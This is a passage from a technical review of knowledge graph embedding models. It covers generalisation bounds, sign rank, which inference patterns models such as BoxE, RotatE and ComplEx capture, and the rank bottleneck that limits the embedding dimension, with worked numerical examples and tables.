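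error on all cells < error on observed cells + √[(k(n + m) log₂(16em/k) − log₂ δ) / (2|S|)].

The bound holds for any true matrix, even pure noise. In that case, no low-rank matrix will fit the observed cells well, and the bound holds because the first term on the right is large.

For a matrix with 100,000 rows and 100,000 columns and one cell in ten observed, the square root in the bound is about 0.10 at rank 5. A rank-5 matrix that fits the observed cells perfectly is therefore wrong about fewer than 10% of all cells. At rank 200 the square root is 0.54, so the bound allows more errors than random guessing would make. For a fully expressive model, which can produce every pattern, the logarithm of the number of patterns is the number of cells, nm. The square root is then at least √(nm/2|S|), which never falls below about 0.71 even if the training set covers the entire matrix, so the bound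 gives no useful guarantee however much data is available.

Two conditions limit what the bound implies for knowledge graphs. First, the observed cells must be a random selection. Srebro and colleagues call this a strong assumption, and a knowledge graph does not satisfy it because it lists only true facts. Second, the bound covers only the average error across cells. True facts are so rare in a graph such as FB15k-237 that a model that predicts false for every cell has a tiny average error, even though it identifies no true facts. *Estimation of Simultaneously Sparse and Low Rank Matrices* (2012) applied the counting argument to links in a graph and obtained a tighter bound by requiring the matrix to be sparse as well as low in rank.

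The dimension a model needs depends on the table. For a single relation it is the sign rank, the smallest rank of a real matrix with the prescribed pattern of plus and minus signs. Alon, Moran and Yehudayoff (2015), in *Sign rank versus VC dimension*, compared it with the VC dimension of the table itself. Here the rows of one fixed table play the part of the models, and the VC dimension indicates how many entries of an unknown row a learner must see to work out the others, given that the row is one of those in the table. This VC dimension is never larger than the sign rank, but it can be far smaller:

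- If it is 1, the sign rank is at most 3. A relation that pairs each head with a tail of its own, as "is the capital of" pairs cities with countries, is of this kind. Three coordinates are enough for any number of pairs.
- If it is 2, the sign rank of an N × N table can be almost as large as √N. An explicit case with a sign rank above the fourth root of N is the table of which points lie on which lines in a finite projective plane.

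A table can be easy to learn and still need long vectors. A model with short vectors cannot store such a table, and a model with vectors long enough to store it loses the guarantee given by the low-rank bound. *Lower Bounds for Approximate Sign Rank* (2026) proves that a similar gap remains even when the vectors may get a limited share of the entries wrong. Alon and colleagues relate their result to an earlier argument by Ben-David, Eiron and Simon that no universal method of turning data into vectors and then separating them linearly can preserve good generalisation guarantees in general.

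### Two families that share only their relations

Trouillon and colleagues suggested that this link between sign rank and VC dimension could lead to a theory of what embedding models can learn. They added that such learning guarantees require training and test facts from the same distribution. Their own tests on family trees violated this condition, and all their models failed to transfer what they had learned from complete families to an incomplete one. A smaller version of the test, using DistMult with two coordinates, shows why.

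Two people, a and b, are sisters, and the training set contains every sister and grandfather fact about them, true or false. Two others, c and d, are also sisters, but the training set contains only their sister facts. No training fact links one pair to the other. Since a and b are sisters and neither is the other's grandfather, one would hope that the model also rejects grandfather(c, d).

Let sister = (1, −2), grandfather = (−1, 0), a = (1, 1) and b = (1, −1). A fact is true if its score is above zero. For example, sister(a, b) = 1 × 1 × 1 + 1 × (−2) × (−1) = 3, and grandfather(a, b) = 1 × (−1) × 1 + 1 × 0 × (−1) = −1. All facts about a and b come out right. For c and d, compare a copy of a and b with another choice:

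| Score | c = (1, 1), d = (1, −1) | c = (0.5, 1), d = (−0.5, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| sister(c, c) | −1 | −1.75 |
| sister(d, d) | −1 | −1.75 |
| sister(c, d) | 3 | 1.75 |
| grandfather(c, c) | −1 | −0.25 |
| grandfather(d, d) | −1 | −0.25 |
| grandfather(c, d) | −1 | **0.25** |

Both choices fit every sister fact in the training set, but with the vectors in the right-hand column, the model predicts that c is the grandfather of her own sister.

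The sister facts constrain only part of each vector. They hold exactly when the second coordinates of c and d have opposite signs and, in each vector, the square of the first coordinate is less than twice the square of the second. The signs of the first coordinates are free, and grandfather(c, d) depends only on those signs. Changing the sign of d's first coordinate therefore keeps every sister fact true but reverses the prediction for grandfather(c, d). A fit drawn at random, with plus and minus equally likely, predicts grandfather(c, d) correctly half of the time.

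Some of what the model learns from one pair carries over to the other. The vector for grandfather makes grandfather(c, c) negative for any c whose first coordinate is not zero, so the model has learned that people are not their own grandfathers, but not how the two relations are connected.

Adding a hundred complete families would not fix this. Trouillon and colleagues pointed out that further families place no constraints on the vectors of c and d. They do constrain the relation vectors, which all families share, but whatever those vectors are, we can set c = a and d = −a. Then sister(c, c) and sister(d, d) both equal sister(a, a), which is negative because a is not her own sister. Reversing one vector reverses the sign of the score, so sister(c, d) = −sister(a, a), which is positive as required. Likewise, grandfather(c, d) = −grandfather(a, a) is positive, so the model again makes c her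 sister's grandfather. This construction works in any dimension, for any number of complete families, and for ComplEx and RESCAL as well. The correct fit, c = a and d = b, is also always available.

A logical rule such as "if x is a sister of y, then x is not a grandfather of y" applies to everyone, whereas an embedding model learns each person's vector separately. In practice, negative sampling would add some false facts that link the two pairs, such as sister(a, c). These would narrow the choice of vectors for c and d, but with enough coordinates DistMult could still fit either completion, since it can fit any symmetric table and all the tables here are symmetric.

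### Networks that memorise noise and still generalise

Ten years ago a series of experiments on image recognition showed that the ability to memorise and the ability to generalise can sit side by side in one model. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained standard neural networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They then replaced the labels with random ones and trained the same networks again with the same settings. One of them, a version of the Inception network with 1.6 million parameters, gave these results:

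| Labels | Accuracy on training images | Accuracy on test images |
|---|---|---|
| True | 100% | 85.75% |
| Random | 100% | 9.78% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy. Training on random labels took only somewhat longer than training on the true labels. On ImageNet, which has about a million images and 1,000 classes, a larger network reached 95.2% training accuracy on random labels. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a simple two-layer network with 2n + d weights can produce any labelling of n data points with d coordinates each, a counterpart to the theorems on full expressiveness.

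The model class, its size and the training method were the same in both rows of the table, so none of these alone can explain the difference between 86% and 10% test accuracy. Capacity measures explain it poorly for the same reason. Rademacher complexity, for example, measures how well a class fits random labels on average, and it is close to its maximum for these networks. Switching off the usual regularisers, which penalise complicated fits, lowered test accuracy by only a few points.

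Researchers have since found the same behaviour in other kinds of model and named it benign interpolation. Most of the explanations that Sterkenburg and colleagues reviewed have the same structure: many models fit the data perfectly, the training algorithm tends to select the simple ones, and simple models generalise. "Simple" may mean small weights, a smooth function or a short description. Sterkenburg and colleagues object to the last step because they know of no theorem that links the simplicity of an individual model to generalisation, as the classical theorems do for the capacity of a class of models. What counts as simple also depends on the language used to describe the model. The last step might be justified if the world, or the way people collect data about it, favours simple patterns, but that assumption would need support for each kind of data.

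According to the volume hypothesis, perfect fits that generalise occupy far more of the space of possible weights than those that don't, so a perfect fit drawn at random, without training, would probably generalise. The family table has 16 possible completions, but a model may have many more weight settings for some of them than for others. In that case, choosing weights at random would not make all 16 completions equally likely.

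In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) estimated how many weight settings of a small image network reach each combination of training and test accuracy. Their networks had 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each either +1 or −1, and learned from 30, 300 or 600 images. Networks trained by gradient descent, the usual step-by-step method, generalised better than randomly chosen networks that fit the training images perfectly, but this advantage generally shrank as the training set grew.

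Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, studied a case much closer to embedding models, the recovery of a low-rank matrix as a product of other matrices. With two factors, this is the product of query vectors and candidate vectors, and the width of the network is the embedding dimension. They proved that as the width grows, a random fit becomes no better on unseen measurements than a random matrix chosen without looking at the data, whereas earlier work had proved that gradient descent generalises well. Multiplying more matrices together improves a random fit, and with enough of them it generalises perfectly. Most embedding models use shallow, wide products, so the coin toss in the two-completions argument fairly describes a random fit for them, and any success has to come from training.

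### Training does not pick a fit at random

The main objection to the two-completions argument is that no one trains an embedding model by drawing from all the perfect fits. Gradient descent follows one path from its starting vectors to a particular fit. The existence of fits that make Dan his own parent is irrelevant if training never reaches one.

In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) provide evidence for the objection. They trained Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to memorise the edges of graphs. A network can do this by lookup, with an arbitrary vector for each node and a weight matrix that stores the edges, much like the RESCAL construction in the previous section. It can also arrange the vectors geometrically, so that nodes several steps apart on the same path also have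 similar vectors. Both methods fit the edges equally well, but only the geometric arrangement contains information about longer paths.

Noroozizadeh and colleagues' main test used graphs of up to 50,000 nodes, in which many separate paths of equal length start from one root. The model saw all the edges, and for 75% of the paths it also learned to name the first node after the root when given the last node. It then did this on the remaining paths with up to 100% accuracy. The geometric arrangement appeared even when the model trained on edges alone. Difficulty learning the lookup does not explain this. Training produced the lookup in small networks when the researchers froze the node vectors, and on small graphs the lookup took two training steps while the geometric arrangement took about a hundred. In a simpler two-layer model, they traced the preference for the geometric arrangement to the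 way training favours the dominant directions of the graph, but they did not settle why it occurs in deep networks.

The objection therefore shows that a fully expressive model need not memorise, but full expressiveness still gives no reason to expect anything else. The frozen and unfrozen networks could both represent the lookup, and they differed in which weights training could change. In the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, the same networks generalised or failed to generalise depending on the labels. In both cases, something other than expressiveness determined which solution the network learned.

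Training does not always select the right fit, either. In the two-family example, keep the relation vectors fixed and train c and d on their sister facts with the logistic loss and a penalty on long vectors, as Trouillon and colleagues did in their experiments. The wrong fit in the right-hand column of the table has both a lower loss and shorter vectors than the correct one. The solution with the lowest penalised loss has the form c = (0, t) and d = (0, −t), which gives grandfather(c, d) a score of exactly 0, or a probability of one half under the logistic function.

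## Inference patterns and what a model can capture

In the two-family example, the relation vectors did not stop the model from making c the grandfather of her own sister, d. If the vectors for sister and grandfather had enforced the rule that nobody is both to the same person, any vectors for c and d that made them sisters would also have made grandfather(c, d) false. Researchers therefore study which rules a model's relations can enforce, and use this as an indication of its ability to generalise.

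They sort rules by form. An inference pattern is a rule template, such as "if r(x, y) then r(y, x)". Filling in a relation gives a rule, and the rule yields new facts. Sun and colleagues studied symmetry, antisymmetry, inversion and composition, and Abboud and colleagues compared models on seven patterns:

| Pattern | Template | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetry | r(x, y) ⇒ r(y, x) | If France borders Spain, Spain borders France. |
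| Antisymmetry | r(x, y) ⇒ not r(y, x) | If Carl is a parent of Ann, Ann is not a parent of Carl. |
| Inversion | r₁(x, y) ⇔ r₂(y, x) | Carl is a parent of Ann exactly when Ann is a child of Carl. |
| Composition | r₁(x, y) and r₂(y, z) ⇒ r₃(x, z) | If Carl is the father of Ann and Ann is a parent of Dan, Carl is a grandfather of Dan. |
| Hierarchy | r₁(x, y) ⇒ r₂(x, y) | If Paris is the capital of France, Paris is a city in France. |
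| Intersection | r₁(x, y) and r₂(x, y) ⇒ r₃(x, y) | If Carl is a parent of Ann and a male relative of Ann, he is her father. |
| Mutual exclusion | never both r₁(x, y) and r₂(x, y) | Nobody is both the sister and the grandfather of the same person. |

The relations in one rule must all differ, so composition excludes transitive relations such as "is an ancestor of", for which r₁, r₂ and r₃ would be the same.

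### Exactly and exclusively

Abboud and colleagues say that a model captures a pattern if some parameter setting satisfies the pattern exactly and exclusively. *ExpressivE* formalises this definition by fixing the relation parameters and letting the entity vectors vary. The setting satisfies a rule exactly if, for all entity vectors, the conclusion is true whenever the conditions are. It satisfies the rule exclusively if it enforces no other rules that produce new facts, apart from rules that follow logically from the first one and rules whose conditions can never be true.

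TransE shows why the definition needs the word "exclusively". Suppose a fact counts as true when the head plus the relation lands within a distance ε of the tail, with the same ε for every relation. For every capital to be a city in its country, the ball of radius ε around head + capital must lie inside the ball around head + city. A ball can only lie inside another of the same radius if the two coincide, so both relations must have the same vector. Every capital is then a city in its country, but every city in France is also the capital of France, so TransE does not capture hierarchy.

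To capture a rule, a model must satisfy it for any entity vectors at all. Without this requirement, capture would add nothing to full expressiveness, because a fully expressive model can fit the true table of any graph and so satisfy every rule that holds in it. Even a lookup table can do this if someone first fills in all the true facts. Gutiérrez-Basulto and Schockaert, in *From Knowledge Graph Embedding to Ontology Embedding*, required a rule to hold for all vectors so that it would also apply to entities that join the graph later, with vectors from another source such as a text description.

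### Boxes, half-turns and real numbers

BoxE shifts each entity's point by the other entity's bump and then checks the head box and the tail box. Exchanging x and y exchanges the two shifted points. Six of the seven patterns then become simple conditions on the boxes:

- Symmetry: the head box and the tail box of r are equal.
- Antisymmetry: the head box and the tail box of r do not overlap.
- Inversion: the head box of r₁ is the tail box of r₂, and the tail box of r₁ is the head box of r₂.
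- Hierarchy: the boxes of r₁ lie inside the boxes of r₂.
- Intersection: the boxes of r₃ contain the overlap of the boxes of r₁ and r₂.
- Mutual exclusion: the head boxes of r₁ and r₂ do not overlap, or their tail boxes do not.

The two families needed mutual exclusion. If the head boxes of sister and grandfather do not overlap, c's shifted point can lie in only one of them. So whatever vectors training gives c and d, the model cannot make c both the sister and the grandfather of d.

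BoxE does not capture composition, because y's bump affects both conditions but not the conclusion. Suppose, in one coordinate, that all the boxes of father, parent and grandfather run from −1 to 1. Let x and z be at 5 and y at 0, with a bump of −5 for y and 0 for the others. In father(x, y), x moves to 5 − 5 = 0 and y stays at 0, so the fact is true. In parent(y, z), y stays at 0 and z moves to 0, so this fact is also true. But in grandfather(x, z), x stays at 5, outside the box. Larger boxes for grandfather do not help, since x and z can move further out while y's bump grows to match. Abboud and colleagues point out that the bumps, which make BoxE fully expressive, also stop it from capturing composition.

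RotatE captures composition because angles add. If father turns a coordinate by 30° and parent turns it by 40°, grandfather turns it by 70°. Two relations are inverses if they turn by opposite angles. A relation is symmetric if applying it twice leads back to the start, so each coordinate turns by either 0° or 180°. TransE also captures composition and inversion, by adding and reversing shifts, but it fails on symmetry. Shifting twice by r leads back to the start only if r is zero, and a zero shift relates every entity to itself and, as Sun and colleagues note, pulls the vectors of related entities together.

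In ComplEx, swapping head and tail has the same effect on the score as negating the imaginary part of the relation vector. If the relation vector is real, the swap changes nothing and the relation is symmetric. If it is purely imaginary, the swap negates the score, as in the earlier example with r = i, and the relation is antisymmetric. Two relations are inverses if their vectors differ only in the sign of the imaginary part.

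### One rule, several rules, mixed rules

A model that can capture one rule of a certain form may be unable to capture two such rules together. For example, if x is a brother of y and y is the mother of z, then x is an uncle of z. The same is true if y is the father of z. TransE can capture either rule alone by setting uncle = brother + mother or uncle = brother + father. Capturing both requires brother + mother = brother + father, which makes mother and father the same vector. RotatE has the same problem, with rotation angles in place of vectors.

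Abboud and colleagues therefore asked whether a model captures a single rule of each pattern, and whether it captures every finite set of such rules. In the table, "one" means that the model captures only single rules, and "many" means that it captures any finite set.

| Pattern | BoxE | TransE | RotatE | DistMult | ComplEx |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetry | many | no | many | many | many |
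| Antisymmetry | many | many | many | no | many |
| Inversion | many | one | many | no | many |
| Composition | no | one | one | no | no |
| Hierarchy | many | no | no | one | one |
| Intersection | many | one | one | no | no |
| Mutual exclusion | many | many | many | one | one |

Some of these entries depend on how rules interact. For example, if r₁, r₂ and r₃ are pairwise inverses, then r₁ must be symmetric. TransE can represent a symmetric relation only with a zero shift, so it handles single inversions but not all sets of them.

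Under a strict reading of "exclusively", the entries for composition in TransE and RotatE would both be "no". TransE composes relations by adding shifts and RotatE by adding angles, and the total is the same in either order. A model that makes the father of a parent a grandfather must therefore also make the parent of a father a grandfather, so a man's mother becomes the grandfather of his children. *Faithful Differentiable Reasoning with Reshuffled Region-based Embeddings*, by Pavlovic, Sallinger and Schockaert, describes this as a basic limitation of both models.

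Real graphs also mix patterns. Abboud and colleagues consider the rule that if x and y are cousins and y has a child z, then x and z are relatives. Cousins and relatives are both symmetric, so in RotatE each turns every coordinate by 0° or 180°. The rule requires the angles of cousins and hasChild to add up to the angle of relatives. The angle of hasChild must then also be 0° or 180° in every coordinate, which makes hasChild symmetric, so every child becomes a parent of their own parent. RotatE can represent the two symmetries and the cousin rule separately, but combining them forces this false conclusion.

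A few facts can have the same effect if the rotated head has to match the tail exactly. In *Fantastic Knowledge Graph Embeddings and How to Find the Right Space*, Nayyeri, Xu and colleagues describe a graph in which eBay has a business relationship with Amazon, Amazon has a joint project with Microsoft, and eBay is a customer of Microsoft. Business relationships and joint projects are symmetric, so the model represents them with half-turns. Together they lead from eBay to Microsoft, so "is a customer of" must also consist of half-turns, and the model infers that Microsoft is a customer of eBay. Ownership also becomes symmetric if one company both owns another and runs a joint project with it. Nayyeri and colleagues estimate that the model would make more than 90 million wrong inferences from the roughly 100 million ownership links between companies in the EU. In practice a tail only has to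 be close to the rotated head, which gives the model more room to avoid these errors.

BoxE handles mixtures better, since Abboud and colleagues proved that it can capture any consistent finite set of rules drawn from all the patterns except composition. The construction first makes boxes equal wherever a symmetry or an inversion requires it. It then makes boxes overlap where hierarchies and intersections require it, and enlarges them until these rules hold. Each antisymmetric relation and each pair of mutually exclusive relations also gets its own coordinate. A fact must pass the test in every coordinate, so boxes that do not overlap in that one coordinate are enough to stop two conflicting facts from both holding. For the 237 relations of FB15k-237, mutual exclusion would take at most 27,966 coordinates, one for each pair of relations. That is many more than researchers use, but it does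 not grow with the number of entities, unlike the 3.4 million coordinates in the proof of full expressiveness.

### Mothers, fathers and parents in bilinear models

The difference between full expressiveness and capture is clearest in bilinear (or multiplicative) models, which represent each relation as a matrix between the head and tail vectors. Most of these models are fully expressive. However, Gutiérrez-Basulto and Schockaert proved that if the rule "R implies S" holds in a bilinear model for all entity vectors, the matrix of R must equal the matrix of S times some number α ≥ 0, unless S is true of every pair.

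A CP model with two coordinates can violate the rule "a mother is a parent". Let parent = (1, 1) and mother = (1, 0), and count a fact as true if it scores at least 1. Let p₁ be the product of the head's and tail's first coordinates, and p₂ the product of their second coordinates. Mother then scores p₁ and parent scores p₁ + p₂. A pair with p₁ = 1 and p₂ = −3 gives mother a score of 1, which is true, and parent a score of −2, which is false. More generally, whenever two relation matrices are not proportional, some pair of vectors gives the first relation a high score and the second a low one.

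Proportional matrices allow only a single hierarchy. Suppose the matrix of mother is half that of parent, so that mother is true when parent scores at least 2. Every mother is then a parent, but a pair that scores 1.5 for parent is not a mother and her child. Suppose also that every father is a parent, with the matrix of father 0.8 times that of parent. Father is then true when parent scores at least 1.25, so every mother is also a father. Other multipliers may reverse the roles or make the two relations equal, but one will always imply the other, because each relation that implies parent is a cut-off on the same score and the stricter cut-off implies the looser one. The same reasoning explains the "one" for mutual exclusion in the table. If sister excludes both grandfather and parent, the matrices of grandfather and parent must both be negative multiples of the matrix of sister, so one of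 the two relations implies the other.

ComplEx can still fit the complete table of mothers, fathers and parents for any list of people, since it is fully expressive. Both rules then hold for everyone on the list, but only because of these people's particular vectors. The relation vectors do not guarantee that the rules hold for anyone else.

Gutiérrez-Basulto and Schockaert also proved that a composition rule can hold in SimplE only trivially, meaning that either its conditions are never true together or its conclusion is always true. An entity's head and tail vectors are independent in SimplE. For almost any x and z, we can therefore choose a person y whose tail vector makes father(x, y) true and whose head vector makes parent(y, z) true. If the rule that father(x, y) and parent(y, z) imply grandfather(x, z) held, x would have to be a grandfather of z for all these pairs.

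The "one" for hierarchy in the table depends on the test of whether a rule holds. Using a stricter test, Fatemi, Ravanbakhsh and Poole (2019) proved in *Improved Knowledge Graph Embedding using Background Taxonomic Information* that neither ComplEx nor SimplE can enforce even a single hierarchy, which they call subsumption, unless the two relations are equivalent. Their test requires parent to score at least as high as mother for every possible pair of entity vectors, and higher for some. Suppose that parent scores 2 and mother scores 1 for some pair. Reversing the sign of the head's vector changes these scores to −2 and −1, so mother now scores higher and the test fails. Abboud and colleagues, like Gutiérrez-Basulto and Schockaert, also consider all possible entity vectors, but only require that mother is never true while parent is false. With a threshold of 1, both facts are false after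 the sign change, so the rule still holds.

The result of the more lenient test depends on the threshold. With the logistic function and a cut-off of one half, the threshold is a score of 0. Half of a positive number is positive, so mother and parent are true of exactly the same pairs, and the model fails to capture the one-way rule under this test too.

Fatemi and colleagues solved the problem by allowing only entity vectors without negative entries. With the earlier vectors mother = (1, 0), father = (0, 1) and parent = (1, 1), the products p₁ and p₂ can no longer be negative, so parent's score, p₁ + p₂, is always at least as high as those of mother and father. Mother and father therefore each imply parent, but neither implies the other. The restricted model, SimplE⁺, is still fully expressive, and its general bound on the dimension is only one higher than SimplE's. The theorem about proportional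 matrices therefore does not rule out hierarchies in a bilinear model whose entity vectors stay within a suitable region.

### Models built for sets of rules

Some of TransE's failures come from using the same tolerance ε for all relations. If each relation had its own, the ball for "is a city in" could be larger than the ball for "is the capital of" and contain it. *ExpressivE* builds on this idea. For each coordinate, it plots the head's number on the horizontal axis and the tail's on the vertical axis, so every pair of entities is a point in a plane. A relation is a parallelogram in each of these planes, and a fact is true if the pair's point lies inside the relation's parallelogram in every plane.

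A hierarchy then holds when one parallelogram lies inside another, as with BoxE's boxes. Composition works too, because each entity has a single vector and no bumps. Suppose father is true when the tail's number exceeds the head's by 9 to 11, and parent when it exceeds it by 8 to 12. The region for father lies inside the one for parent, so every father is a parent. If x is the father of y and y is a parent of z, then z's number exceeds x's by 17 to 23. If grandfather is true for any difference from 16 to 24, the composition rule holds. The sides of a parallelogram can also have different slopes, which makes the order of the steps matter. For example, doubling 3 and then adding 10 gives 16, while adding 10 first and then doubling gives 26.

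TransE and RotatE, by contrast, capture only what *ExpressivE* calls compositional definition, in which r₃ holds for exactly the pairs connected by an r₁ step followed by an r₂ step. General composition allows r₃ to hold for other pairs too. The relation "is a relative of" requires general composition because a cousin's child is a relative, but so is an aunt. *ExpressivE* was the first model shown to capture both hierarchy and general composition.

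Sets of composition rules remained a problem. Pavlovic and colleagues study closed path rules, in which a chain of relations of any length from x to z implies a direct relation from x to z. They say that relation parameters capture a whole set of such rules faithfully if two conditions hold. First, if a fact follows from the known facts by the rules, every choice of entity vectors that fits the known facts must make it true. Second, if a fact does not follow, some choice of entity vectors must fit the known facts and leave it false.

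For facts that follow from the rules, the first condition removes the freedom that the two-completions argument relies on, but only once the relation parameters are fixed at a setting that captures those rules.

According to Pavlovic and colleagues, models based on parallelograms, or on the octagons of a later model, are known to capture such sets only under restrictive conditions. They cannot handle a set in which r₁ and r₂ lead to r₃ while r₃ and r₄ lead back to r₁. Pavlovic and colleagues suggest that the trouble comes from comparing the head's first number only with the tail's first number, the second only with the second, and so on. Their own model, RESHUFFLE, compares numbers in different positions and requires only that one be no larger than the other. Suppose, for example, that

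- father(x, y) requires x's second number to be at most y's third,
- parent(y, z) requires y's third number to be at most z's first, and
- grandfather(x, z) requires x's second number to be at most z's first.

If the first two facts are true, then x₂ ≤ y₃ ≤ z₁, so the third is true for any choice of vectors. In the reverse order, parent(x, y) and father(y, z) give x₃ ≤ y₁ and y₂ ≤ z₃. These inequalities have no number in common, so they do not imply that x is a grandfather of z.

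RESHUFFLE can faithfully capture any set of closed path rules without circular dependencies, and some sets that have them. The construction fails for the rule "r₁(x, y), r₂(y, z) and r₁(z, u) imply r₂(x, u)". Applying this rule repeatedly derives r₂ along a path with some number of r₁ steps, one r₂ step, and then the same number of r₁ steps. The relation parameters come from a finite diagram, which cannot check that two arbitrarily large counts are equal.

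Pavlovic and colleagues therefore limit the number of inference steps, where a step is one application of a rule with two conditions. For any set of closed path rules and any limit fixed in advance, some RESHUFFLE model reasons correctly up to that limit. It accepts the facts that follow, and with enough random numbers per entity it almost never accepts others. Beyond the limit, it still accepts the facts that follow but may also accept others. They argue that this is enough in practice, because the network that computes the entity vectors has a fixed number of layers and so can only carry out a limited number of steps.

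### From capturing a pattern to predicting facts

If a model's relation parameters enforce a rule, the model can learn it from the many families whose facts are complete and apply it to a family whose facts are not. Full expressiveness does not guarantee this ability. But capture, like full expressiveness, is only an existence claim. It means that some parameter setting enforces the rule, not that training will find that setting.

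Suppose a graph lists a thousand women as both mother and parent of their children, and Ann only as the mother of Dan. A BoxE model can fit these facts with the boxes of mother inside the boxes of parent, and it then predicts parent(Ann, Dan). Because BoxE is fully expressive, it can also fit them with part of a mother box outside the parent box and with Ann and Dan placed so that they land in that part, and it then does not predict parent(Ann, Dan). The training facts give no reason to prefer either fit. Whether models learn the nested boxes in practice is an empirical question.

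Pavlovic and colleagues call the ability to capture rules a necessary condition for learning them. This is true if a rule must hold for all vectors, but a benchmark only tests the entities in its graph, and a model can get their facts right without enforcing any rule. On FB15k-237, for example, DistMult nearly ties with ComplEx, although ComplEx captures antisymmetry and inversion and DistMult captures neither.

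A list of captured patterns also doesn't show how many vectors each pattern allows for a relation. Nayyeri and colleagues observe that some models that can provably infer patterns perform worse in practice than models that cannot, and they call the yes-or-no question of whether a model can infer a pattern the coarsest possible criterion. They instead count the vectors that satisfy the pattern. A symmetric relation in TransE has only one possible vector, zero, whatever the dimension. In RotatE each coordinate has two possible values, so ten coordinates allow 1,024 vectors. The choice is unlimited for a relation without constraints, and every further pattern that involves the symmetric relation reduces its choice again.

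An unwanted rule can sometimes improve a model's benchmark results. RotatE always makes the composition of two symmetric relations symmetric, which is wrong in general. But 4 of the 11 relations in WN18RR are symmetric, and one of them accounts for more than a third of the dataset's facts. Abboud and colleagues think this error is part of the reason RotatE had a higher MRR than BoxE on that benchmark.

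Many regularities in real graphs have exceptions. Gutiérrez-Basulto and Schockaert give the example that Peter Jackson directed *The Fellowship of the Ring*, which makes it plausible that he also directed its sequel, *The Two Towers*. This composition pattern is often right, but a model that enforced it exactly would also infer that George Lucas, who directed *Star Wars*, directed *The Empire Strikes Back*, which Irvin Kershner directed.

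## Underfitting when the embedding dimension is too small

Unlike a lookup table, a model with too few numbers per entity cannot fit even the facts it was trained on. In most embedding models, this underfitting happens because the embedding dimension d limits which tables of scores the model can produce.

In these models, a score is the dot product of a query vector and a candidate's vector. If the query vectors are the rows of a matrix H and the candidate vectors are the rows of a matrix E, the table of all scores is HEᵀ. Each row of the table is a weighted sum of the d columns of E, with the query vector as the weights, so the table has rank at most d. A stronger query encoder, such as a large neural network, can compute better weights but cannot raise the rank above d. Badreddine and colleagues call this limit a rank bottleneck.

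Ranking by Euclidean distance, as TransE does, hardly loosens the limit. The negative squared distance between a query vector q and a candidate embedding e is 2q·e − ‖e‖² − ‖q‖², and the last term is the same for every candidate. A dot product of vectors with d + 1 coordinates therefore gives the same ranking.

### Three candidates and one coordinate

Suppose the only candidates are Ann, Bea and Dan, represented by the numbers −2, −0.5 and 3. The query is also a single number q, so the scores are −2q, −0.5q and 3q. If q is positive, the order is Dan, Bea, Ann, and only Dan scores above zero. If q is negative, the order is Ann, Bea, Dan, and both Ann and Bea score above zero. For nonzero q, the model can therefore produce two of the six possible orders and two of the eight possible labellings.

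The answer to sister(Ann, ?) is Bea, but no value of q puts Bea first, because her number lies between the other two. Other numbers would allow Bea to come first, but then someone else would be in the middle and could not come first.

With two coordinates, all six orders become possible if the three points do not lie on one line, but two of the eight labellings are still impossible. Three coordinates allow all eight. For one query on the FB15k-237 graph, with 14,541 candidates, a model with d = 200 can produce at most about 2¹⁵¹³ of the 2¹⁴⁵⁴¹ labellings, according to the counting formula that Badreddine and colleagues use.

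### All graphs or one graph

Most of those missing labellings describe graphs that nobody would want to store. Badreddine and colleagues therefore distinguish universality from realisability. Universality, the subject of the theorems on full expressiveness, means that a model can represent every graph with a given number of entities. Realisability means that it can represent one particular graph.

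The dimension also depends on how closely the scores have to match the facts, and they consider three tasks:

- Ranking: for each query, every correct answer scores above every wrong one.
- Signs: correct answers score above zero and wrong ones below zero.
- Distributions: for each query, all correct answers share one high score and all wrong ones share one low score. Software that combines or samples from the model's probabilities may need this.

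For a graph with |E| entities, the dimension must be at least:

| Task | Every graph of this size | One given graph |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking | \|E\| − 1 | sign rank − 1 |
| Signs | \|E\| | sign rank |
| Distributions | \|E\| − 1 | rank − 1 |

Here, rank and sign rank refer to the graph's own table of true and false facts, which has one row for each query. The requirements in the middle column are impractical for large graphs. Those in the last column can be far smaller, and they differ greatly from one another.

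A table that matches 200 capitals with their 200 countries has sign rank 3, so the theorem requires only two coordinates for ranking, and two are enough. If the countries are spaced evenly around a circle and each query vector points at the right country, that country scores 1 and its two neighbours score 0.9995. However, the table's ordinary rank is 200, so a model that must give all 199 wrong countries exactly the same score needs at least 199 coordinates.

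### A polynomial for each query

Computing the sign rank of a large table is NP-hard, so no efficient method is known and probably none exists. Badreddine and colleagues therefore calculate an upper bound, using a construction that Alon, Frankl and Rödl published in 1985.

Suppose the candidates are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and candidate t has the vector (1, t, t², …). Its dot product with a query vector is then the value at t of the polynomial whose coefficients are the entries of the query vector. A polynomial that crosses zero wherever a correct answer stands next to a wrong one can give every candidate the right sign.

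If the family members are numbered 1 to 4 in the order Carl, Ann, Bea, Dan, the query sister(Ann, ?) needs a polynomial that is positive at 3, Bea's position, and negative at 1, 2 and 4. The polynomial −8.75 + 6t − t² crosses zero at 2.5 and 3.5, and its coefficients give the query vector (−8.75, 6, −1). Bea's vector is (1, 3, 9), so her score is −8.75 + 18 − 9 = 0.25. Ann and Dan each score −0.75, and Carl scores −3.75.

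A polynomial with κ crossings needs κ + 1 coefficients. A query with c correct answers causes at most 2c crossings, since each answer has at most two wrong neighbours. If no query has more than c correct answers, then 2c + 1 coordinates are enough for all signs and rankings, however many entities there are.

The order of the candidates matters too. If the correct answers stand next to each other, they form one block with two crossings at most. Badreddine and colleagues used a quick sorting method that places entities close together when they often answer the same query. They applied it to FB15k-237 and three larger biomedical graphs, with queries in both directions:

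| Graph | Entities | Average answers per query | Most answers to one query | Sufficient d (2c + 1) | Sufficient d after reordering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FB15k-237 | 14,541 | 3.8 | 4,364 | 8,729 | 1,185 |
| Hetionet | 45,158 | 21.7 | 15,036 | 30,073 | 7,105 |
| ogbl-biokg | 93,773 | 37.5 | 29,328 | 58,657 | 6,051 |
| openbiolink | 180,992 | 18.1 | 18,420 | 36,841 | 8,471 |

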